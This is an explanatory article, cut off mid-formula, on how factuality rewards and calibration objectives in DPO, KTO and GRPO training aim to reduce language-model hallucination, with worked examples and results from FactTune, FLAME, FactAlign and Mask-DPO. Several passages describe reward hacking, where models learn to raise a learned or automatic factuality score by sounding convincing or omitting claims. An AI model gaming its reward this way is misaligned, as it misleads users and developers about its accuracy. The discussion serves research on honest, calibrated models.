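# Factuality rewards and calibration objectives in preference optimization and reinforcement learning

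## Why might imitating human answers teach a model to make things up?

Factuality rewards and calibration objectives are training signals for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A factuality reward gives a model a higher score when the statements in its answer are true. A calibration objective gives it a higher score when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers have proposed both as remedies for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

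Much of the case for factuality rewards and calibration objectives comes from a suspicion that ordinary training can teach a model to make things up. Developers teach a model to answer questions by showing it answers that people wrote. Those people knew things the model does not, so a model that copies their manner may end up asserting facts it has no grounds for. Knowledge mismatch is the gap between what the writer of a training answer knew and what the model knows.

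### How a model learns to answer questions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pre-training, developers fit those probabilities to a very large body of text. The resulting base model absorbs many facts but is awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a plain account of the whole training process, Yoav Goldberg (2023) notes that a base model may follow a question with more questions, since real texts often do.

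The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Researchers also call this behavior cloning when the answers are demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answer, and a scoring mechanism gives that answer a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less so. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects human judgments and usually comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

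On-policy training uses answers sampled from the current model as it changes. Offline preference optimization uses a fixed set of ranked or labeled answers collected beforehand.

Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with a weather forecaster. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

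### Guessing what the demonstrator knew

In an early statement of the problem, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao (2021) considers a model that imitates a person who acts on information the model cannot see. To match the person's behavior, the model has to guess that information from whatever else it has, and then act as confidently as if it had observed it.

The argument rests on a standard identity of probability:

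P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the demonstrator writes, and h is the information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. P(x | h) is the probability that a demonstrator who knows h writes x, and P(h) is the model's own belief about h, given what it can see. Behavior cloning pushes the model toward P(x), the overall distribution of what demonstrators write. Picking an h at random according to P(h), then writing what a person who knew h would have written, produces the same distribution. A perfect imitator therefore behaves as if it had guessed the missing fact at random and then written as though it knew the guess was true.

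Suppose the demonstrator always knows where a person was born and always says so without hedging. The model estimates from one person's name and profession that the chances are 50% for Leeds, 30% for York and 20% for Hull. The best imitation states each city as fact at those rates, so it says "She was born in Leeds" half the time. It never says "probably Leeds", because a demonstrator who knew the answer would not have written that. Training also penalizes hedging, because SFT scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's words. If the model sets aside 10% of its probability for "I don't know", every real answer becomes 10% less probable and the average loss rises by −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. No gain offsets this increase, because the demonstrator never writes "I don't know".

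Despite the word "miscalibrated" in Gao's title, the model in this example is perfectly calibrated in one sense, because it produces "Leeds" half the time and Leeds is right half the time. Kalai and colleagues report that base models are often calibrated in roughly this way, and they show why the pre-training objective encourages it. But the 50% exists only as a sampling frequency, so someone who reads a single answer sees a flat assertion and cannot tell how likely it is to be right.

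In Gao's own example, a person with good common sense rarely needs to ask for help with common-sense questions. A model with less common sense should ask more often, but behavior cloning teaches it to ask as rarely as the person did. In principle, developers could put everything the person knew into the model's context. Gao considers this impractical because so much of what people know in an exchange stays implicit, and his main worry is that no error message appears if the developers forget something. The gap can also be in skill. If the person is better at mental arithmetic, the model will learn to use a calculator too rarely, even though both have seen the same numbers.

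The opposite mismatch occurs when a model has more knowledge than the demonstrator. The model will gather information it does not need and then discard it, so its decision is as poor as the human's. Gao thinks this is less dangerous, though it wastes resources and may lead people to underestimate the model's abilities. A single model can have both faults, being overconfident in one field and too cautious in another. Gao did not expect scaling to fix this, because the imitation objective gives no incentive for calibration at any model size.

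*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the same point and adds a second harm. In its toy problem, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the prize box, so a model trained on records of this expert learns that an opened box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it reasonably picks a box at random, but it then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. It treats its own guess as evidence because every choice in the training data was evidence of what the expert knew. Similarly, a text model that has guessed "Leeds" would go on as though an informed person had written the word, and its next sentence might name a school in Leeds.

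The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, which provide no evidence about the hidden fact, and to count only outside observations as evidence. Guessing and then acting on the guess is a reasonable strategy for a gambler looking for the best slot machine, provided that he can use the payouts to correct his guesses, but a one-off factual answer brings no such feedback. Training a model to treat its outputs as interventions also requires an expert who responds to what the model did. A fixed set of demonstrations cannot supply this, because the recorded expert never faced the model's mistakes. Neither more data nor a more powerful model helps. However, the bias should be small where the visible text already contains most of what the expert knew.

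### From hidden information to question answering

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its training data, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off that graph. If the fine-tuning data pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", and that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to output facts it holds. If the data pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*, and that fact isn't in the graph, the same procedure teaches the model to answer without having the fact. Both training answers are correct, but the people who write them can't see which facts the model holds.

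*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) describes the reverse case. If the annotator does not know who succeeded Joe Biden as president and writes "I don't know", but the model does know, training teaches the model to withhold information.

Goldberg restated Schulman's argument in April 2023 and limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes requests for stories or for summaries of a supplied text. When SFT presents a fact that the model lacks, he sees two possible outcomes. The model may memorize that one question and its answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalize and learn the habit of producing answers that look right. This second outcome is harmful, yet generalization is the purpose of fine-tuning. The trainer cannot simply leave out the harmful examples, because nobody has a list of what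 the model knows.

Goldberg's claim that this argument "provably holds" seems too strong. Gao's version comes close to a proof because it describes what a perfect imitator does, however it learned to imitate. Goldberg's version depends on how a real network generalizes from a limited number of examples, which is an empirical question. A network might learn the rule "state the stored birthplace" from the examples where it has one stored, and treat the rest as noise.

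Schulman and Goldberg both applied the argument to the then-growing practice of fine-tuning a small open model on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model takes the place of the human expert, and they predicted that the small model would learn to make things up. In a small test of this, Wee and Baghdadi found more wrong answers, but also more right ones. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) reduced false claims by limiting the training answers to what the base model could recall, but refusals increased.

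### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a demonstrator answers 100 questions about birthplaces, all correctly and in the same confident tone. A model trained on such answers is then given 100 new birthplace questions. It has learned the answers to 60 of them and can only guess at the other 40, where it is right one time in ten. If it has picked up the demonstrator's style, it answers all 100 in the same confident tone, with 64 right (60 learned and 4 lucky guesses) and 36 wrong.

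Now suppose the demonstrator is less informed and says "I don't know" to 30 questions out of 100, mostly about obscure athletes. The model learns to decline questions of that sort. Suppose 10 of the 30 it declines are among the 60 it knows. It then attempts 70 questions, of which it knows 50 and guesses 20. Two of the guesses are correct, so it gets 52 right and 18 wrong.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
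|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the demonstrator who answers everything | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Copies the demonstrator who declines 30 questions | 52 | 18 | 30 |
| Answers exactly what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Adding "I don't know" to the demonstrations has halved the number of false statements here. But the model has learned to give that answer where the human demonstrators lacked the information, which doesn't always match where it lacks the information itself. As a result, it still invents 18 birthplaces and withholds 10 that it could have given.

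The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Counting only right answers favors the model that guesses (64) over the model that answers exactly what it knows (60).

### What reinforcement learning was supposed to fix

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg all suggested reinforcement learning as a solution. Gao argued that a consistently over- or underconfident agent earns less reward, so training on reward pushes it toward calibration. Goldberg argued that made-up answers may occasionally succeed but score badly over many attempts, so the model learns to rely on what it knows or abstain. The proposal combines three separable ingredients: the model's own samples, negative feedback, and a reward that ranks a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer.

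The model's own samples matter because they show whether it can find the correct answer, which a human demonstration does not. When the model attempts the 40 questions it does not know, nine in ten of its attempts are wrong, and the trainer discovers this without having a list of those questions. This argument does not depend on a particular algorithm. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, and Wee and Baghdadi used no reward. They let a model answer questions, checked the answers, replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", and fine-tuned on the result.

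SFT trains the model only on answers to imitate and gives it no negative feedback, even when the examples come from the model itself. Goldberg borrows an argument from learning theory that a careless or hostile teacher who chooses all the examples can leave a learner with a wrong hypothesis by withholding the cases that would expose it. A learner who can propose an answer and hear "no" avoids this problem, as long as the teacher replies truthfully. Negative feedback does not require fresh samples, though. Offline preference optimization lowers the probability of rejected answers, which may come from an earlier version of the model or from a different model.

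The ranking treats abstention separately from right and wrong answers. Under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so the policy with 64 right answers scores best. Training therefore still favors guessing, even though the model learns from its own samples and some of them get low scores. Goldberg suggested a very high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, and warned that the values are hard to get right.

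Even with all three in place, two further conditions must hold. First, the model needs some internal signal that separates the 60 questions from the 40. Without one, the reward can teach it only to answer everything, answer nothing, or avoid whole topics. Schulman thought that models do seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. Second, the model must occasionally say "I don't know", because reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that never appears. Schulman therefore proposed using behavior cloning first to teach the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

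### Early doubts

Readers raised objections under Goldberg's post within weeks. One noticed that Schulman's account seems to assume light fine-tuning, which leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If developers update all the weights, training on the Han Solo question may simply teach the model that the film is called *Solo*, and giving that answer later would not be dishonest.

This objection is right about the film but does little for the general case. A later commenter replied that a model fine-tuned on the populations of some countries still does not know the populations of the others, and has now practiced supplying such figures. Goldberg had also allowed for the objection when he remarked that memorizing one pair is harmless. Even that may do harm, however. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the errors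 that follow fine-tuning to new facts interfering with similar old ones, a mechanism that does not depend on copied confidence.

Another commenter cited InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that Schulman had worked on. The commenter said its published results showed less hallucination after SFT than in the base model, then an increase after RLHF, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Someone else replied that the gap between SFT and RLHF appeared only in the largest model. If the result holds, it is evidence against the simple claim that imitation causes hallucination and reinforcement learning removes it. It is weaker evidence against the three-part cure, because RLHF of that kind rewards what people prefer and does not rank abstaining above a false answer.

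Any repair to fine-tuning would also have limits. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would make false statements even if their pre-training text contained no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a lower bound on the error rate: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. On this account, mismatched demonstrations add to a problem that base models already have. Later training can still suppress such errors, since a model may learn to abstain, but it would have to do more than avoid mismatched answers.

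Gao's own doubt had the widest implications. A reward that captures what developers care about is hard to write, and a learned reward is no safer, because a policy trained to raise a score will find unintended ways to raise it. Researchers call this reward hacking, or an instance of Goodhart's law. Schulman conceded part of the point in his talk. Long answers mix true and false claims, and the reward models OpenAI used at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, without usefully measuring how much more accurate the preferred answer was. The people ranking answers often could not check the facts, so they approved of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

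Gao suspected that a policy trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning could inherit the faults of both, either, or neither, depending on the details. Developers usually limit the second stage with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gao objected that this penalty treats every kind of change alike, so it penalizes a model that only becomes more honest about its uncertainty as much as one that learns to game the reward. He wanted a penalty that is small for corrections to calibration and large for everything else, and he doubted that adjusting the strength of the existing one would be enough.

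## How does preference tuning on automatic factuality scores work?

Preference tuning for factuality ranks answers, as RLHF does, but an automatic fact-checker takes the place of the human raters. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, worked out the basic recipe, known as FactTune. They had a practical reason to leave people out, since professional fact-checkers had needed about nine minutes per biography and 505 biographies had cost about $2,000. FactTune has five steps:

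1. Sample several answers to each prompt from a language model.
2. Split each answer into atomic claims, statements that contain a single fact.
3. Score each claim for truth.
4. Average the scores within each answer. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, prefer the one with the higher average, and drop ties.
5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of offline preference optimization.

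Tian and colleagues used ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so this gave them up to 13,320 pairs without human labels. They built a second dataset of similar size from questions about 150 medical conditions.

FactTune supplies two of the three ingredients in the proposed cure, negative feedback and, at least roughly, the model's own samples. It lacks the third, ranking abstention above a false answer, because an answer without claims has no average factuality score to compare.

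### Splitting and checking claims

FactTune's main scorer is *FActScore* (2023), which measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. In FactTune, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small model fine-tuned for fact-checking compares each one with the subject's Wikipedia article. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 scores 0.8.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies of famous people come close to meeting these assumptions, but a wrong birthplace still lowers the score no more than a wrong film title.

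Factual precision also ignores how much an answer contains. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, point out that a model could score very well by making only the one statement it is surest of. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes with a measure that counters this. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, describes SAFE as a language model that checks claims against Google Search. Before checking, SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own and discards those it judges irrelevant. The accompanying measure, F1@K, combines precision with a kind of recall. If an answer makes T claims, S of them supported, and a reader wants K facts, then:

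P = S / T, R = min(1, S / K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 20, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.80 and an F1@K of 0.53. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 24 has a precision of 0.67 and an F1@K of 0.73. The longer answer scores higher on F1@K although it contains eight unsupported claims instead of two.

Mistakes in the extraction step affect both tools. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", and extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their tool, VeriScore, processes each sentence in context and extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. Three annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons.

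Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 3%. The rest were inconclusive, often because a claim was too vague or because no result connected its parts. VeriScore counts these inconclusive claims as unsupported, though some may be true but hard to look up, so a low score does not mean that an answer contains many false claims.

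### Scoring claims without a reference text

Many subjects have no good reference article, so Tian and colleagues built a second scorer that uses only the model's own confidence. It relies on earlier findings that a large model's most consistent answers are more likely to be right. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B, a small model from Meta, then answers the question 20 times, and a simple rule groups answers that use the same words. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 15 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.75.

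An ambiguous question can lower the score. If asked only what Ma plays, for example, a model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half.

A less obvious weakness is that the largest group of answers may not match the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flutist and all 20 answers are "cello", the false claim still scores 1, because the score measures only how consistently the model answers the question. This probably matters less than it seems, since a model that consistently answers "cello" will rarely write "flute".

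### One pair of answers

The two scorers can rank the same pair differently. Suppose a model writes two short biographies of a fictional chemist, and a Wikipedia article covers every point in them. The last column shows how many of 20 resampled answers fall into the largest group.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was she born? | Leeds (true) | York (false) | 10 |
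| In what year? | 1931 (true) | 1931 (true) | 16 |
| What did she study? | Chemistry (true) | Chemistry (true) | 18 |
| Where did she teach? | Durham (true) | Oxford (false) | 9 |
| What prize did she win? | Davy Medal (false) | Not mentioned | 5 |
| Reference-based score | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/4 = 0.50 | |
| Reference-free score | 2.90/5 = 0.58 | 2.65/4 = 0.66 | |

The reference-based scorer ranks A higher, and A is more accurate. The reference-free scorer ranks B higher. It gives the birthplace 0.50 in both answers, although only A has the right city, and it lowers A's score for naming a prize because the model's guesses about prizes vary widely. B avoids this penalty by leaving the prize out. Training on pairs like this one teaches a model to avoid topics it is unsure about, but can't teach it which of two guesses is correct.

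### The DPO loss

DPO trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to maximize the average of:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. π₀ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

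As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Under that model, the probability that answer w beats answer l is σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The loss for one pair is:

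L = −log σ( β log[π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)] )

Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. At the start, both are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose A is the preferred answer in the example and β is 0.1. If training raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers B's by 3, the difference between the logarithms is 5, the term inside σ is 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

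The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would be the same if both answers became less probable, A by 1 and B by 6. The formula also leaves out the factuality scores, so a pair scored 0.80 and 0.50 has the same effect as one scored 0.80 and 0.79. Because the loss treats each answer as a whole, it favors the false claim about the Davy Medal in A and penalizes the correct year of birth in B.

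### What FactTune gained

Tian and colleagues tested their models on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives average claims per answer for Llama-2-7B. The SFT model is the starting point for both kinds of tuning, and the chat model is Meta's own version, trained with human feedback.

| Llama-2-7B model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
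|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Reference-based tuning | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Reference-free tuning | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Reference-based tuning worked better, producing 61% fewer false claims in biographies than the SFT model and 40% more true ones. Reference-free tuning removed almost as many false claims, but the number of true claims also fell, from 12.19 to 11.31. In the same test on Llama-1, it fell more steeply, from 13.78 to 10.59. Some of the gain from reference-free tuning in biographies therefore comes from making fewer claims. On medical questions, reference-free tuning of Llama-1 slightly raised the number of false claims, from 6.31 to 6.88.

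To test for reward hacking, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. The checkers found that reference-based tuning raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed. For medical answers, they found a rise from 66% to 84%, while FActScore showed a rise from 53% to 81%. Both improvements were real, but FActScore exaggerated the medical one.

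The tuned models also wrote drier, simpler and less conversational sentences, and some of their biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the reference-based model as less conversational than the SFT model on 78% of 40 questions for Llama-1 and 66% of 32 questions for Llama-2.

All the training answers came from Llama-1-7B, including those used to train Llama-2. The Llama-2 results therefore show that preference tuning can work on another model's samples. But Llama-1-7B was an older model of the same size and family, and its answers probably contained little information that Llama-2-7B lacked, so this was an easier test than training on answers from a better-informed source.

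### Training on answers that contain more than the model knows

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran that test in a pilot study for *FLAME*. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies both from memory and with retrieved documents. The documents made its answers much more accurate. They then used both sets of answers as training data and tested the resulting models without documents.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | FActScore (%) | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
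|---|---|---|---|
| None, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, writing with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on answers from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more factual over less factual answers from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answers with documents over answers from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In this experiment, the model with documents takes the place of the informed demonstrator. For SFT, the better-informed answers were slightly worse training data, but a 2.2-point gap in one small experiment is weak evidence of knowledge mismatch. The damage was large for DPO, where the preferred answer in each pair contained details from a document that the model would not have at test time. Training therefore rewarded the model for writing as if it had looked things up.

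Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, saw the same effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they added a reference document to the prompt for the preferred answers only, the share of correct sentences fell from 49% before tuning to 39% after. The tuned model wrote about twice as many correct sentences as before, but nearly three times as many incorrect ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two prompts caused the drop. Neither experiment can separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of unfamiliar wording, because answers written with a document differ from the model's own in both. But they do show that training on a preferred answer doesn't necessarily help, even when the answer is true.

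FLAME, short for factuality-aware alignment, applies this lesson to general instructions. Lin and colleagues started with 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and used a language model to separate those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual instructions only, they replaced the human answers with ones the pre-trained model wrote after seeing five examples. With Llama-2-70B, this change to SFT alone raised FActScore on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5% and cut false claims per answer from 26.8 to 19.5.

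The DPO stage combines two sets of preference pairs. In the first, the SFT model judges which of its own answers follows the instruction better. The second covers only factual instructions, and a fact-checker with retrieval picks the most and least accurate of the model's answers. Lin and colleagues dropped a factual pair if its answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, because the pair would then train the model on helpfulness as well as factuality.

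| Llama-2-70B model | FActScore (%) | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary DPO made biographies longer and less accurate. The complete FLAME model was 5.6 points more accurate than the ordinary model, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time on general instructions. But its biographies were still less accurate than those from FLAME's SFT stage, with nine more false claims each. Its DPO stage is therefore better understood as limiting the accuracy lost in training for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues used only the factual pairs, starting from ordinary SFT, accuracy rose but the model won only 41% of comparisons on general instructions. They concluded that FLAME improves factuality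 without reducing helpfulness. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed only parts of the results for FLAME and FactAlign.

### Labels for single sentences

FactTune and FLAME both pass one judgment on a whole answer, although the checker has already found out which parts are false. FactAlign, Huang and Chen's method, uses this finer information with the help of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, with no second answer to compare. Leaving aside the weights for good and bad examples, the loss is:

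good: 1 − σ(β(q − z)), bad: 1 − σ(β(z − q))

Here q is the log ratio from the DPO loss, log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], and z is the policy's average drift from the reference model. Training raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, relative to this drift.

Single labels suit sentences well because DPO would need two alternative sentences that continue the same text, which an ordinary set of sampled answers rarely contains. In FactAlign, Huang and Chen treat each sentence as an answer to the prompt plus everything written before it. A sentence counts as good if the evidence supports all its claims, and a whole answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. The final loss is the answer term plus twice the sentence term. They also sampled new answers from the updated model for each of three rounds, which makes FactAlign closer to on-policy training than FactTune is.

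On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers, FactAlign raised the F1@100 of Gemma-2B from 61.7% to 86.5%. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer roughly doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were unsupported suggests that unsupported claims also rose, from about 15 to about 28 per answer. F1@100 still increased because it also rewards answers for getting closer to 100 supported facts. The larger Llama-3-8B already wrote long answers. Its precision improved from 71.9% to 78.5%, with about six fewer unsupported claims per answer by the same estimate.

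Huang and Chen also measured what each part of the method contributes. Gemma-2B scored 77.1% after one round of training with the full method and 73.1% without the sentence-level loss. Without the general preference data, the model began to repeat itself and scored 61.3%, no better than before the tuning.

Mask-DPO trains on preference pairs, as DPO does, but avoids rewarding false sentences or penalizing true ones. A specialized model called ANAH-v2 marks each sentence as true or false, and the DPO loss counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one. The ignored sentences stay in the text as context. In the chemist example, if each claim had its own sentence, training would no longer favor the Davy Medal or penalize the year 1931.

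Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others on new topics. The share of true sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO with the same annotator reached 68.4%, so the masking accounts for about a third of the gain. The same annotator both labeled the training data and graded these answers, which may inflate the scores. FActScore on the same questions rose less, from 19.4% to 25.6%.

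Mask-DPO raised FActScore on biographies, which were not part of the training, from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues also applied FactTune to the same base model. It scored 38.0%, only slightly lower than Mask-DPO, and gave more true claims (15.9 per biography).

They argue that the training changed what the model knows as well as how it answers. In their test, each model wrote up to 256 answers to a question and the annotator picked the best one. The tuned model stayed ahead, which they would not expect if training had only made good answers more frequent. But its lead shrank from 23 points with one answer to 13 points with 256. The score is also based on the share of true sentences, which a model can raise by learning to leave out doubtful ones. The experiment therefore does not rule out that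 training changed only how the model answers.

### Transfer to other subjects and tasks

A developer would want a model trained on biographies to become more truthful in general. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested this with five preference losses, including DPO and KTO, on two chat models. They trained on biographies of famous people and tested on new biographies, open-ended factual requests, questions with a false premise, and short factual questions. These are the results for DPO, in percent:

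| Test | Llama-2-7B: before | Llama-2-7B: after | Llama-3-8B: before | Llama-3-8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| Open-ended requests | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |

Open-ended answers improved a little. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten combinations of model and loss. Llama-2 improved on false premises under every loss, while Llama-3 got worse under four of the five.

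Other results suggest that whether the gains transfer depends more on the task than on the topic. Mask-DPO's gains carried over to new topics and to biographies, both of which require long answers. FactAlign also worked on topics that its training data did not cover, although much of that gain came from the general preference data. When Huang and Chen trained Gemma-2B on half of the LongFact topics, it scored 72.2% on the other half, compared with 68.2% with general data alone and 61.4% with neither. Lin and colleagues found no significant differences among their models on short multiple-choice questions, whether or not the models had factuality tuning.

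Yuan and colleagues blame under-alignment, their term for tuning that barely changes how a model behaves outside the training task. As evidence, they counted the words in the tuned Llama-2 model's answers that the original model would have ranked lower. Such words were less than a third as common in open-ended answers as in biographies. This may explain why open-ended answers improved so little, but not why Llama-3 lost 27 points on false premises, which is a large change in behavior on a test that the word count did not cover. Learning from thousands of biographies to supply confident details might well make a model less inclined to question a premise, but the experiment doesn't test that either.

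Their remedy is to add about 2,000 preference pairs, each concerning a single claim. They ask the model several times whether a claim from its biographies is true, keep the claims on which its answers conflict, and mark the correct answer as preferred over the wrong one. For Llama-3 with DPO, this raised the average over the four tests from 72.6% to 76.2%, still below the untuned model's 78.2%. With three of the other four losses, the tuned model scored higher than the untuned model.

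## How does reinforcement learning reward true claims in long answers?

FactTune and FLAME check a batch of answers once and then train on the results. Reinforcement learning keeps checking new answers during training, so the feedback applies to errors the model currently makes. This also gives the model more opportunities to find answers that the checker scores too highly.

### Group relative policy optimization

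Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, set out the procedure in full. One training step goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward, rᵢ.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
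4. Make every token of an answer with a positive advantage more probable, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

GRPO keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling, and a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, as in DPO. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. The critic is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO avoids training one by using the group's mean reward instead.

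Suppose four biographies of the same person earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean, 0.6, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.12, gives advantages of about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training therefore reinforces the first biography and discourages the last two, while the second has no effect. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59 would give the same advantages, so dividing by the standard deviation can turn small errors by the checker into large updates. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group.

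Sampling from the current model changes what counts as a good answer. Tong Chen and colleagues point out that the preferred answers in a fixed dataset still contain errors, and that training keeps reinforcing those errors even after the model has changed. In GRPO, an answer counts as good only if it scores above the average of the answers sampled from the current model. Once the model stops inventing prizes, for example, the comparison depends on its remaining errors. The answers also cannot contain details copied from a document the model never saw, which was the problem in Lin and colleagues' pilot study. However, the checker has to score every sampled answer during training, so its speed matters much more.

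### Precision, detail and relevance

Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. VeriScore counts the claims in each answer. If it finds T claims, S of them supported, the reward is:

R = S / (1 + T) + a log(1 + S) + b J

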